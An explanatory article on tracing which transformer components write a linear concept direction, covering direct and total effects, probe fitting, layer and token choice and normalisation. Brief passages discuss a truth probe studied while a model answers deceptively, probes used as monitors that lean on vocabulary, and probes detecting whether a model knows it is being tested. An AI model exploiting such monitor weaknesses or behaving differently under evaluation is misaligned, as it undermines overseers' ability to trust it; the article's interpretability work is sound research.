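# Tracing which parts of a language model write a linear concept direction

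## What does it mean for part of a model to write a concept?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that, for many concepts, these numbers shift along one particular direction when the concept is present. For example, they shift one way when a text praises a film and the opposite way when it scorns one, so a simple classifier called a linear probe can recover the text's sentiment from the numbers alone. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, have several methods for finding which parts of the network put the concept into these numbers. They usually say that such a part "writes" the concept. The word has at least three different meanings, and a part can write a concept in one sense but not in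 the others.

### The residual stream as a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called the embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that much later work has adopted. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer computes something from the vector ("reads") and adds the result back to it ("writes"). The stream itself does no computing, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative.

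Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. For the token at position i, a head gives a weight to that token and to each earlier one, and then copies over a transformed, weighted mix of their residual streams. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a head's output as

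head output at i = Σ a_ij · x_j · W_OV, summed over all positions j up to i

where a_ij is the weight on position j, x_j is the residual stream there, and W_OV is a matrix that the head learned in training. The heads of a layer work in parallel and their outputs simply add. The MLP layer then works on each position separately, so it cannot fetch anything from another word. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Those intermediate numbers are the neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector of its own to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is.

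At one token, after any given layer, the residual stream is therefore

x = embedding + head outputs + MLP outputs + biases

with the sums running over all layers so far. The biases are constants that the model adds whatever the text. A component is anything that supplies a term to this sum: the embedding, a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. The equation is exact. The one complication is layer normalisation, a rescaling that most models apply to the copy of the stream that each layer reads. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that for a fixed input it comes down to one scaling factor, plus a part that one can fold into the neighbouring weights. The sum survives, but the factor depends on the whole stream, so a large addition by one component slightly changes what later components receive from all the others.

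### Concept direction and concept score

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, generated short film reviews from a template with slots for an adjective and a verb. In the positive version the reviewer might find the film incredible and enjoy it; in the negative version the film is horrible and the reviewer hates it. They then looked for a vector w that points from the residual streams of the negative adjectives towards those of the positive ones. There are several ways to fit such a vector, and the simplest subtracts the average negative stream from the average positive one. The vector w is the concept direction. The concept score of a residual stream x is the dot product

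S = w · x

which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive review should score higher than a negative one. Tigges and colleagues call this number the "sentiment activation", and other groups call it a probe score. One of their directions came from just 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, and its extreme values still fell on recognisably good and bad words in the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

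Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis that concepts lie along straight lines as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They give counterexamples in which a model represents a concept across several interacting dimensions or along a curved surface. For such a concept, S captures only the part that lies on the line, so an explanation of S explains only that part.

The score also has no natural unit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports toxicity scores averaging 102.5 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 0.43 in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, but these numbers can't be compared across models. Only differences in score between texts, within one model and at one layer, are informative. This is why so much of the work relies on contrast pairs, which are two matched prompts that differ in the concept, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible".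 The two prompts have the same length and format, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other, and subtracting their scores removes most of what they share (the topic, the grammar, the fact that somebody is giving an opinion). Any other differences between the prompts remain. If the positive words in a dataset are also more common than the negative ones, the difference in score reflects word frequency as well as sentiment.

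### Direct effect, total effect and use

Suppose the score at some layer and token is high, and somebody says that a certain attention head wrote the concept there.

This may mean that the head itself added a vector pointing along w. Since x is a sum, each component's share of S is the dot product of w with that component's output. This share is the component's direct effect on the score and leaves out everything that later components do in response.

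Saying that a head writes a concept can also mean that S would have been different if the head had done something else. To test this, we can change the head's output, run the rest of the model with that change, and measure how far S moves. The size of that movement is the total effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines effects by the routes a change can take through the network. The total effect includes every route, the direct effect includes only the direct path from the component to the quantity being measured, and the indirect effect includes all the other routes. The paper measured the model's score for its next word, but the same definitions apply to S.

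Listeners often hear a further claim, that the model relies on this direction when it produces its output. Neither effect on S bears on that, because use depends on what happens downstream of the score. One test is to delete the direction and let the model continue from

x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

which has a concept score of exactly zero and is otherwise the same vector. If the output changes, the model was using something along w. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction, 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy disappeared on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews. A null result is harder to read. As Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold a redundant copy of the information elsewhere, or reach the same answer by another path.

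### A toy model with three components

A very small model shows how much these claims can differ. Its residual stream has two entries, and w = (1, 0), so S is the first entry. The target is the last token of a film review, where three components add to the stream.

The embedding adds (0.5, 0) for both reviews, because both end in the same word. In layer 1, an attention head attends to the adjective and adds (0, 2) if it was "great" and (0, −2) if it was "terrible". In layer 2, an MLP layer reads the second entry. If that entry is positive, the MLP adds 1.5 times its value to the first entry. Otherwise it adds nothing.

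| Component | Adds on the positive review | Adds on the negative review | Direct effect on the gap in S | Fall in S if the component takes its negative-review value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Attention head | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 0 | 3 |
| MLP layer | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |

The positive review scores 3.5 and the negative one 0.5. A direct tally attributes the whole gap of 3 to the MLP layer and none to the head, because the head's output is at right angles to w. But only the head carries information about the adjective to this position. If we replace the head's output on the positive review with its output on the negative one, the MLP layer reads −2 instead of 2 and adds nothing, so the score drops to 0.5. The head therefore affects the concept score indirectly, by changing what the MLP layer adds.

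The total effects in the last column add up to 6, twice the gap of 3. This happens because the head and the MLP layer are on the same route, and breaking it at either point removes the full 3. Total effects, unlike direct effects, don't always sum to the gap, so reading them as percentages of responsibility is a mistake.

We haven't yet specified how the model chooses its next word. If it picks "great" over "terrible" using the first entry of the stream, deleting w removes the sentiment from the output. But if it uses the second entry, deleting w has no effect on the output, because the prediction depends on the head's vector and the MLP layer's contribution is a by-product. The numbers in the table are the same in both cases, and a probe along w still separates the reviews perfectly.

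Real models show the same pattern. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, splits the output of MLP layers into a part along a truth axis and a part perpendicular to it, then runs the model with only one of the parts. The perpendicular part cannot change the score at its own layer, but later layers converted some of it into signal along the axis. Removing a random direction instead, as a control, changed the measure of how well the axis separated true from false statements by at most 0.001.

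A component's total effect can also be smaller than its direct effect, because later components can make up for its loss, a behaviour known as self-repair. McGrath and colleagues knocked out layers in a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller than the loss of the layer's direct contribution, even though the layers after it had lost their input too. In their examples, when they knocked out one attention layer, a later one sharply increased its own contribution. A large direct effect therefore doesn't guarantee that the score depends on the component.

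### Why trace a probe?

An accurate probe shows that a concept is readable at a certain layer. It doesn't show how the concept got there. It also doesn't show that any later part of the model reads it, since the residual stream can carry information left over from earlier processing.

To explain how a model came to represent a concept, a trace has to start from the concept's score. Most tracing work has instead started from the model's output and worked backwards, but a model can represent a concept and never express it. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and then describes what the platform did about it. The model may well predict a harmless word like "removed". A trace from that word explains why the model predicted it, but not how it came to represent the toxicity.

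Their experiments on Gemma-2-2B suggest that the two traces lead to different parts of the model. They switched off sparse features, which are learned units finer than a head or an MLP layer, that appeared in only one trace. Switching off the features found only from the toxicity probe lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Switching off those found only from the output changed the next token every time but moved the score by only 0.7. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where switching off the features found only from its probe lowered the score by under a third and changed a quarter of the next tokens. The next token is also a narrow test of whether the model uses a direction, because the direction could shift the probabilities of words without changing which is most likely, or affect the text only a sentence later.

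Models vary in how much they use a readable direction. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that all four models it tested encode, in linearly readable form, which broader category a thing belongs to, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions had only weak control over the words it predicted. Features within a single direction can also differ in how much they affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. Switching off 16 features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to flipped the true-or-false answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. Switching off the probe-only features changed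 the probe's reading the most. A trace of S may therefore find some components that affect what the model does and others that affect only the probe's reading.

The second group also matters to anyone who uses the probe as a monitor. Much of the signal behind Palit and colleagues' toxicity probe came from two features in the first layer. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence, and the other to strong swearing and slurs. The trace therefore shows that the probe depends heavily on vocabulary, which is important to know for anyone using it to detect hostile intent.

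## Which direction, layer and token should be traced?

A trace explains one number, S = w · x, at one layer and one token. If S also varies with word frequency, or if the layer comes before the model has processed a negation, the trace will accurately explain a number that is a poor measure of the concept.

Tigges and colleagues tracked the sentiment score at negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it," through the layers of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. In 96% of their 27 examples, the score changed from negative to positive, or the reverse, between layers 1 and 10. A trace from layer 1 would explain why "doubt" scores as negative, while a trace from layer 10 would explain why it scores as positive.

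### Fitting the direction

To fit a direction, researchers run labelled texts through the model and record the residual stream of each at the chosen layer and token. The simplest direction, as before, is the difference between the positive and negative averages:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Logistic regression instead looks for the weights w and constant b that bring

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

as close as possible to 1 on positive texts and 0 on negative ones. It then keeps w as the direction.

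The covariance-corrected direction, also known as the linear discriminant, starts from the difference of means and adjusts it:

w = C⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Here C is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the stream vary together among texts with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions along which these texts already differ a lot. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score separates them better. In practice C has thousands of rows and researchers estimate it from fewer texts, so the estimate has no inverse. They commonly fix this by adding a constant λ to its diagonal. A very large λ brings back the direction of the plain difference of means, and a smaller λ applies more of the correction.

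Some methods find a direction without labels. K-means sorts the streams into two clusters and subtracts one centre from the other. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the streams vary most.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) fits the direction by intervening on the model. It takes two prompts with opposite sentiment and a trial direction w of length one, and gives one prompt the other's score while leaving the rest of its stream alone:

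x′ = x + (w · x_other − w · x) w

The model then continues from x′, and DAS measures how far the swap has shifted the model's output between "great" and "terrible". It adjusts w by gradient descent to make the swap as effective as possible, then repeats the process. DAS therefore searches for a direction that affects the later layers, whereas the other methods use only the arrangement of the streams.

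### Reading a concept is different from writing it

A vector that reads a concept well can point in quite a different direction from the one the concept adds to the residual stream. Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and took large weights to show where the relevant activity was. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed why this inference fails. They distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data.

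Their example has two measurements. The positive class averages (1.5, 0) and the negative class (−1.5, 0), so only the first measurement carries any information about the class. Within each class the covariance matrix is

C = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

which means that the two measurements share some noise: when the second falls by 1, the first rises by 2 on average. The best classifier uses the second measurement to cancel this noise. Working out C⁻¹(3, 0) gives weights proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative measurement gets twice the weight of the informative one. The correction is worth making, because it raises the correlation between score and class from 0.83 to 0.92.

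Now suppose that these two measurements are the entries of a tiny residual stream, and that three components each add a vector to it.

| What the component adds | Score along the difference of means, (1, 0) | Score along the classifier's weights, (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The concept: (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Something unrelated, in the second entry only: (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| The shared noise: (2, −1) | 2 | 0 |

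The largest contribution along the classifier's weights comes from a component unrelated to the concept. Using the difference of means avoids this error but wrongly counts the component that writes the noise as a contributor. Averaging over many contrast pairs removes both errors if the unrelated outputs don't depend on the class, but both remain on a single prompt.

Haufe and colleagues also convert a filter to its pattern by multiplying the filter's weights by the covariance of the pooled data from both classes. With classes of equal size, pooling them changes the top-left entry of the covariance matrix from 1.02 to 3.27. Multiplying the matrix by the weights (1, 2) then gives (2.67, 0), where the second entry is zero, as it should be.

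The same thing happens in general. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, derive it for language models. Write Δ for the difference of means and π for the share of positive texts. The full covariance is C + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ, and multiplying it by the corrected direction C⁻¹Δ gives

(1 + π(1 − π) ΔᵀC⁻¹Δ) Δ

Everything in the brackets is a single number, so the pattern of the covariance-corrected probe is the difference of means, up to scale.

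In real models, the filter and the pattern can point in very different directions. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 logistic-regression probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when transplanted into a run without reasoning. The cosine between a probe's weights (the filter) and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The pattern and the difference of means had a median cosine of 0.99. The weights also changed more than the difference of means when the training questions changed. Among five versions of a probe, the least similar pair of weights had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means.

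Sadeghi and Becker compared directions across the whole range of λ in three models. The best probes ranked a random positive text above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. The order reversed for steering, which means adding the direction to the stream to change the model's behaviour. On truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. On sentiment, the result was less clear, and the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. These results support the difference of means only indirectly, because steering shows what later layers respond to, not what earlier layers wrote.

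The difference of means is therefore the better default for finding what carries a concept, while the classifier's own weights are the right target for explaining why a particular monitor fired. Palit and colleagues trace the difference of means but measure accuracy with the covariance-corrected direction. The vector they trace probably separates the classes less well than their reported accuracies suggest.

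None of these methods can remove a confound from the labels. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of which instruction a model obeys when two conflict, compares its probes with a classifier that uses only surface features of the prompts. The paper reports a peak accuracy of 0.97 for the covariance-corrected probe, only 17 points above that baseline. If a baseline like this does almost as well as the probe, a trace may mostly find components that detect the surface features.

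### How far the methods agree

Tigges and colleagues used five methods to fit sentiment directions to the adjectives in their template reviews. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions from logistic regression and difference of means had a cosine similarity of 99.1%. The lowest similarity between any two methods was 72.6%, for K-means and DAS. A random direction had a similarity of at most 2.4% with any of the five.

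| Method | Cosine with DAS, GPT-2 small | Extreme-scoring words with the right sentiment, GPT-2 small | Answers flipped on real film reviews, Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 86% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 87.1% | 89% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 86.9% | 80% | 17.4% |
| PCA | 79.9% | 81% | 12.3% |
| K-means | 72.6% | 78% | 14.8% |

The last column shows how often swapping the score between a positive and a negative review reversed the model's verdict, at each method's best layer. DAS reversed it about three times as often as any other method, which is unsurprising because DAS trains on such swaps.

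Tigges and colleagues treat the five directions as noisy approximations of a single one. That is reasonable for describing sentiment in general, but the k-means and DAS directions have a cosine of 72.6%, which puts them about 43 degrees apart. A component could write a vector of length 1 at right angles to the DAS direction, adding nothing to the DAS score but 0.69 to the k-means score. Tracing the two directions could therefore rank the components differently, even though both can be used to detect sentiment.

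Mehrafarin and Konstas found cosines of 0.2 to 0.3, so the 99.1% also shouldn't be taken as a general rule. One possible reason for the gap is that single adjectives in a fixed template vary little apart from their sentiment, which may leave less noise for a classifier to cancel. The strength of the penalty matters too, because logistic regression with a very heavy penalty on large weights gives the direction of the difference of means when the classes are balanced. Computing this cosine for the probe at hand before tracing it takes little work.

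### Choosing the layer

Researchers often pick the layer where the probe is most accurate. But because the residual stream carries earlier additions forward, a concept written at layer 8 may still be readable at layer 20, even if the layers in between did nothing with it. Palit and colleagues therefore look for the layer where the model is building the concept, which they call the belief layer. They take the average score m(ℓ) of the positive texts at each layer ℓ and choose the layer with the largest

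m(ℓ) − m(ℓ − 1)

provided that its probe is nearly as accurate as the best one (within 2–8%).

| Concept | Belief layer in Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Belief layer in Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | Probe accuracy there, Gemma | Probe accuracy there, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 1 | 88.2% | 55.2% |
| Reasoning | 15 | 9 | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| Sentiment | 21 | 15 | 80.1% | 63.0% |
| Toxicity | 22 | 14 | 90.0% | 90.9% |

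Some of these layers are doubtful targets. Toxicity is already readable in the early layers of both models, so the jump at layer 22 in Gemma may show the model amplifying the concept rather than forming it. For truthfulness in Llama, the rule selects a layer where the probe is barely better than chance, and switching off the features found only by that trace hardly changed the score. Gemma's reasoning probe scored the test prompts −21.4 on average at its belief layer, so a trace from there explains why they scored low on reasoning.

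This is partly because the rule uses only the positive texts. If the negative texts' scores rise by the same amount, the gap between the two sets hasn't changed, but the rule still counts the rise. The residual stream's norm also tends to grow with depth, which can increase scores on its own.

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, uses a measure that avoids the first problem and reduces the second. At each layer it divides the distance between the class averages by the spread within the classes:

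D(ℓ) = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(average within-class variance, summed over all entries)

Henry plots D across the layers and cuts the curve at the low points between its peaks. Each resulting stretch of layers is a Concept Allocation Zone. Across 35 models and seven concepts, a concept had 2.20 zones per model on average, so it often doesn't form at a single layer. In Pythia-1.4B, for instance, the separation between texts with different temporal order peaks at layer 4 and again at layer 12. Removing the concept direction reduced the separation by 46.5% in the shallow zone and 77.5% in the deep one.

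The directions at a shallow and a deep peak are also quite different. Their average cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 depending on the concept, though some of these averages come from as few as four models. This difference in direction matters more for a trace than the exact layer does. A component that writes along the shallow direction gets only 12–41% of the credit when the trace uses the deep one. If the direction stayed the same, a trace from a late layer would still find an early writer, because the writer's vector remains part of the sum.

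Zones also have limits. D doesn't account for the direction in which the texts spread, so two layers with the same D can differ in how well a classifier separates them. Henry also warns that a zone doesn't show where the causal computation happens, which can be away from the peak. Nor do the layers transfer reliably between models. In the corrected version of the paper, the seven concepts peak in no consistent order across 29 models, although a companion study with 17 concepts found a moderately consistent order.

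It therefore seems safer to fit a direction at each major peak and trace each one separately than to rely on a single belief layer. Interventions can help to choose between these directions. When Tigges and colleagues swapped sentiment scores on real film reviews, directions from layers near the middle of the model usually had the most effect on its answers.

### Choosing the token

Attention heads never copy from later tokens, so only the last token can reflect the whole text. Palit and colleagues read their scores there for this reason, as do Sadeghi and Becker. Sadeghi and Becker also tried taking the highest score over all tokens, but this separated the classes less well for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models.

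Probing the last token doesn't always work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) probes whether a model represents that it is being tested. In five models, the last-token probe worked best in the middle or later layers. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it separated tests from ordinary use only in the first few layers and was close to chance after that. The study therefore also averages the score over all the prompt's tokens. This average can still be traced, because each component's contribution to it is that component's average contribution over the tokens.

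The alternative is to trace from the word that expresses the concept, as Tigges and colleagues did when they fitted their directions at the adjective. At "great", the embedding already carries much of the sentiment, so the trace mainly shows how the early layers process a single word. At the end of the review, attention heads have to copy the sentiment from other words, so the trace can show which heads and words were involved.

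The direction should be fitted at the same kind of token position as the one being traced. A direction fitted on adjectives may work elsewhere, and Tigges and colleagues held out the verbs in their reviews to test this. But a full stop or the end of a chat prompt differs more from an adjective than a verb does. If the score no longer separates contrast pairs at the new position, there is nothing to trace there.

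## How much does each component add to the concept score directly?

After choosing a target, the simplest way to explain its score is to split it up. The residual stream x is a sum of component outputs c, and the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

S = w · x = Σ w · c

where the sum runs over every component that has added to the target token's stream up to the target layer. The term w · c is that component's direct attribution. Getting all of them takes one forward pass: run the model on the text, record what each component adds, and take the dot product of each record with w.

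Suppose that only three components add anything along w. Attention head A adds 2.0, head B adds 0.8 and MLP layer C adds −0.5. Then

S = 2.0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 2.3

The negative term makes percentages hard to interpret. A and B together account for 122% of the net score. A alone accounts for 87% of the net score, but only 61% of the sum of absolute values (2.0 out of 3.3).

This problem is much larger in real models. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split the score of the predicted next word into contributions from individual neurons and single channels of attention heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted word were typically seven times as large as the net. Ranking contributions by absolute size suggested that a single prediction rested on 3,000 to 200,000 components, while dividing by the net reduced the number to dozens. The smaller number is easier to work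 with, but it relies on assuming that the remaining contributions, which are far larger in total, cancel for reasons unrelated to the prediction. Reporting signed amounts is safer than reporting shares.

The sign of a contribution can also be informative. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compares attention and MLP layers in 14 models. At the layer where truth is most readable, attention adds more along the truth axis than the MLP does, and one layer later the MLP's contribution becomes negative. Removing the part of the MLP's output along the axis made truth more readable again in 17 of 18 tests, so the negative contributions were weakening the signal.

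### Splitting an MLP layer into neurons

Each neuron n adds its output vector u_n multiplied by its activation a_n. Apart from any bias, an MLP layer's direct attribution is therefore

w · (MLP output) = Σ a_n (w · u_n)

For example, the −0.5 from MLP layer C might come from two neurons. One has an activation of 2.0 and w · u = 0.4, so it adds 0.8. The other has an activation of 1.3 and w · u = −1.0, so it adds −1.3. A layer with a small total can contain neurons with large, opposite effects.

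The number w · u_n depends only on the model's weights, so we only need to compute it once per neuron. In many newer models the activation is the product of a gate and a value, but the layer's output is still a sum over neurons, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) notes. The sign of the activation matters in these models because a neuron with a negative activation raises S if its output vector points against w. Searching the weights for neurons whose output vectors point along w would miss these neurons. Oskin found that nearly half of the components behind a prediction had negative activations.

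### When a normalisation scale has to be frozen

The split is exact when the probe reads the raw residual stream and the model adds each layer's output unchanged. It stays exact even if each layer normalises its input, because the recorded outputs already include the effects of that normalisation.

A probe trained on normalised activations is different, because every component influences σ, the number that the normalisation divides the stream by. The usual solution is to take σ from the actual run and treat it as a constant, which researchers call freezing the normalisation:

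S = Σ (w′ · c) / σ + constant

where w′ is w with the normalisation's learned weights folded in. These terms still add up to the score. But they no longer show how much the score would change if a component's output were missing from the sum, because σ would change as well.

Suppose x = (3, 4), w = (1, 0), and the normalisation divides x by its length, 5. The score is then 0.6. A component that added (0, 4) has a frozen attribution of zero, because its output is at right angles to w. Without that component, the stream would be (3, 0), its length would be 3, and the score would be 1. The component lowered the score by 0.4 just by making the stream longer.

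Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from freezing σ in GPT-2 small. For every attention head, they calculated the attribution to the score of the correct next word with σ held fixed. They then subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the normalisation, and recorded how far the word's score moved. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average gap between the two numbers was 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. In a version of the model they fine-tuned to divide by a constant instead of σ, the gap was zero, as expected from the algebra. This is a good reason to fit w on the raw stream where possible.

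Gemma 2 has a further complication, because it normalises a layer's output before adding it to the stream. Gemma 3 does this for both attention and MLP layers, as *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) describes. For a whole layer the solution is to record the output after this step. For a single head, *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derives a split for Gemma 2, which gives a direct attribution of

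w · (g ⊙ o_h) / RMS(o_1 + … + o_H)

Here o_h is the head's output before normalisation, and g ⊙ o_h multiplies each entry by a learned gain. RMS is the root mean square of the entries of the layer's total output. All the heads in the layer share this denominator, so a head's contribution depends on what the other heads write. Suppose every gain is 1, one head writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4). The first head then adds about (0.85, 0) to the stream, whereas on its own it would add about (1.41, 0).

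*LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026), a method for steering models through selected heads, replaces each token's own scale with an average over a set of sample texts. This gives every head one set of weights that works for any text, but the terms no longer add up exactly to the score on a particular text. With frozen scales, the terms should add up exactly, so comparing the sum of the recorded contributions with S is a useful check. A mismatch may mean that the outputs were recorded on the wrong side of a normalisation.

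### From output words to sparse features

The method began as a way of explaining which word a model predicts. A model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final, normalised residual stream with a vector for that word, called the unembedding vector. Using this vector as w gives direct logit attribution ("logit" is the term for a word's score). *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) traces the technique to a 2020 blog post on the "logit lens" by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, leaves normalisation aside and writes the scores of all words as

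logits = W_U a + W_U R(a)

where W_U contains the unembedding vectors, a is one head's output and R(a) is everything that the model computes afterwards. The first term is the head's direct effect, and its indirect effect is inside the second. For a concept score, w replaces W_U, and R(a) stops at the target layer.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to sparse features and named it direct feature attribution (DFA), by analogy. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. Kissane and colleagues trained theirs on the outputs z_1, …, z_H of all the heads in a layer, laid end to end, before the matrix that mixes them into the residual stream. The SAE detects feature i with a long vector of weights, which they cut into one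 slice per head. Leaving out the bias, this gives

f_i (before ReLU) = w_i,1 · z_1 + w_i,2 · z_2 + … + w_i,H · z_H

and each term is the DFA of one head. They also divide each head's term among the earlier tokens that it came from.

The attributions apply to the feature's value before ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The feature's final activation is the value after ReLU. Suppose one head contributes 1.5 and another −1.2, so the feature activates at 0.3. Removing the first head leaves −1.2, which ReLU turns into 0. The activation falls by 0.3, even though the head's attribution was 1.5. A linear probe has no ReLU, so its score doesn't have this problem.

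Kissane and colleagues also developed a variant that doesn't need any text. The SAE has a second vector for each feature, d_i, which it uses to rebuild the heads' outputs. They cut this into slices too and compare their lengths:

share of head k = ‖d_i,k‖ / (‖d_i,1‖ + … + ‖d_i,H‖)

Kissane and colleagues used these shares to list the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and to estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The shares are a rougher guide than DFA. They are the same for every text, and because they can't be negative, they never show a head suppressing a feature. The researchers call them an imperfect proxy, and warn that looking only at features that rely mainly on one head misses what several heads do together.

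Weights can also show which heads pass on a concept direction. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) fits one direction to the stream that an attention layer reads and another to the stream just after the layer adds its output. It calculates from the weights whether a head that reads the first direction writes along the second, and whether the concept draws the head's attention. As a control, it repeats the test with 5,000 random directions that have similar statistics. In every model tested, each concept had at least one head that passed, and the median was six. These heads carry forward a concept that is already in the stream, so the test could miss a head that builds the concept from something else.

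In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to recognise the relation between two named things, such as parent and child, from the separate contributions of the attention heads. With five candidate relations and five examples of each, these probes were right 90–91% of the time in four models, compared with 75–87% for probes on the attention layers' combined output. Their HeadScore adds up each head's part of the probe's decision. The probe learns separate weights for every head, so two heads that add the same vector to the stream can get different HeadScores, which cannot happen with w · c. Popovič and Färber note that the scores explain the probe's decision and not the model's computation.

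### Ranking heads by angle

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, rank heads by the cosine between each head's output and a concept vector v, averaged over a set P of texts that contain the concept:

score of head h = average over P of (a_h · v) / (‖a_h‖ ‖v‖)

where a_h is the output of head h. This also takes only one forward pass per text. They then multiply the outputs of the top few heads by a number s. Setting s above 1 amplifies the heads, and setting it to −1 reverses them.

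Su and colleagues ran their main language experiments on Gemma-2-2B-IT, which has 26 layers of 8 heads. They took concept vectors from existing SAE features for "dog", "San Francisco", "yelling" and "French", with around 100 strongly activating texts for each. For each concept, five heads scored clearly higher than the rest. The "French" heads were all in the later layers. When they ranked the heads again in the base model, before instruction training, only one head changed across the four sets.

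They then asked the model 3,188 questions in French. It normally answered 85.35% of them in French, but with the five heads reversed this fell to 1.66%. Steering with the SAE's "French" vector, at the best strength found, lowered it to 3.98%. For the other concepts, they gave only example conversations. With the "San Francisco" heads reversed, the model listed New York and London among cities in California, and with the "dog" heads reversed, it named the hummingbird as the best-known animal that barks. Multiplying the heads by 10,000 made the model repeat the concept.

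For "reasoning", Su and colleagues used the average activation on 100 maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark as the concept vector, and mildly amplified the top five heads. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.61% to 85.44% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 54.36% to 56.71% in Gemma-7B. The first gain is about 11 of the benchmark's 1,319 questions and could easily be chance. The method also worked on an image classifier, with each label's unembedding vector as the concept vector. Reversing three heads reduced the classifier's accuracy on the chosen label to zero.

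The French result shows that these five heads can control the language of the answer. It is weaker evidence that they normally put "French" into the stream, because reversing a head changes the stream by twice the head's output and also reverses everything else the head writes. Comparing them with five low-ranking heads from the same layers would show how much the ranking contributes. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not causal and that a set of heads may include too many or too few.

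Gemma 2 also normalises a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, a step the paper's equation leaves out. This changes the cosine between a head's output and v because the normalisation multiplies each entry by a different learned gain. The normalisation also divides the output by a single number, which doesn't affect the cosine.

A ranking by cosine can differ from a ranking by direct attribution, because cosine ignores the length of a head's output. Take two heads and a concept direction of length 1:

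| Head | Length of output | Cosine with w | Adds to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Q | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Cosine ranks Q first, although P adds more than three times as much to the score. Q may be the better head to steer with, because most of P's output concerns something other than the concept, and changing Q has fewer side effects. But the dot product is the right measure for explaining why S is high. If the texts all contain the concept, as in Su and colleagues' formula, both measures will also give a high rank to a head that writes along w whether or not a text contains the concept. Comparing each head with a baseline addresses this.

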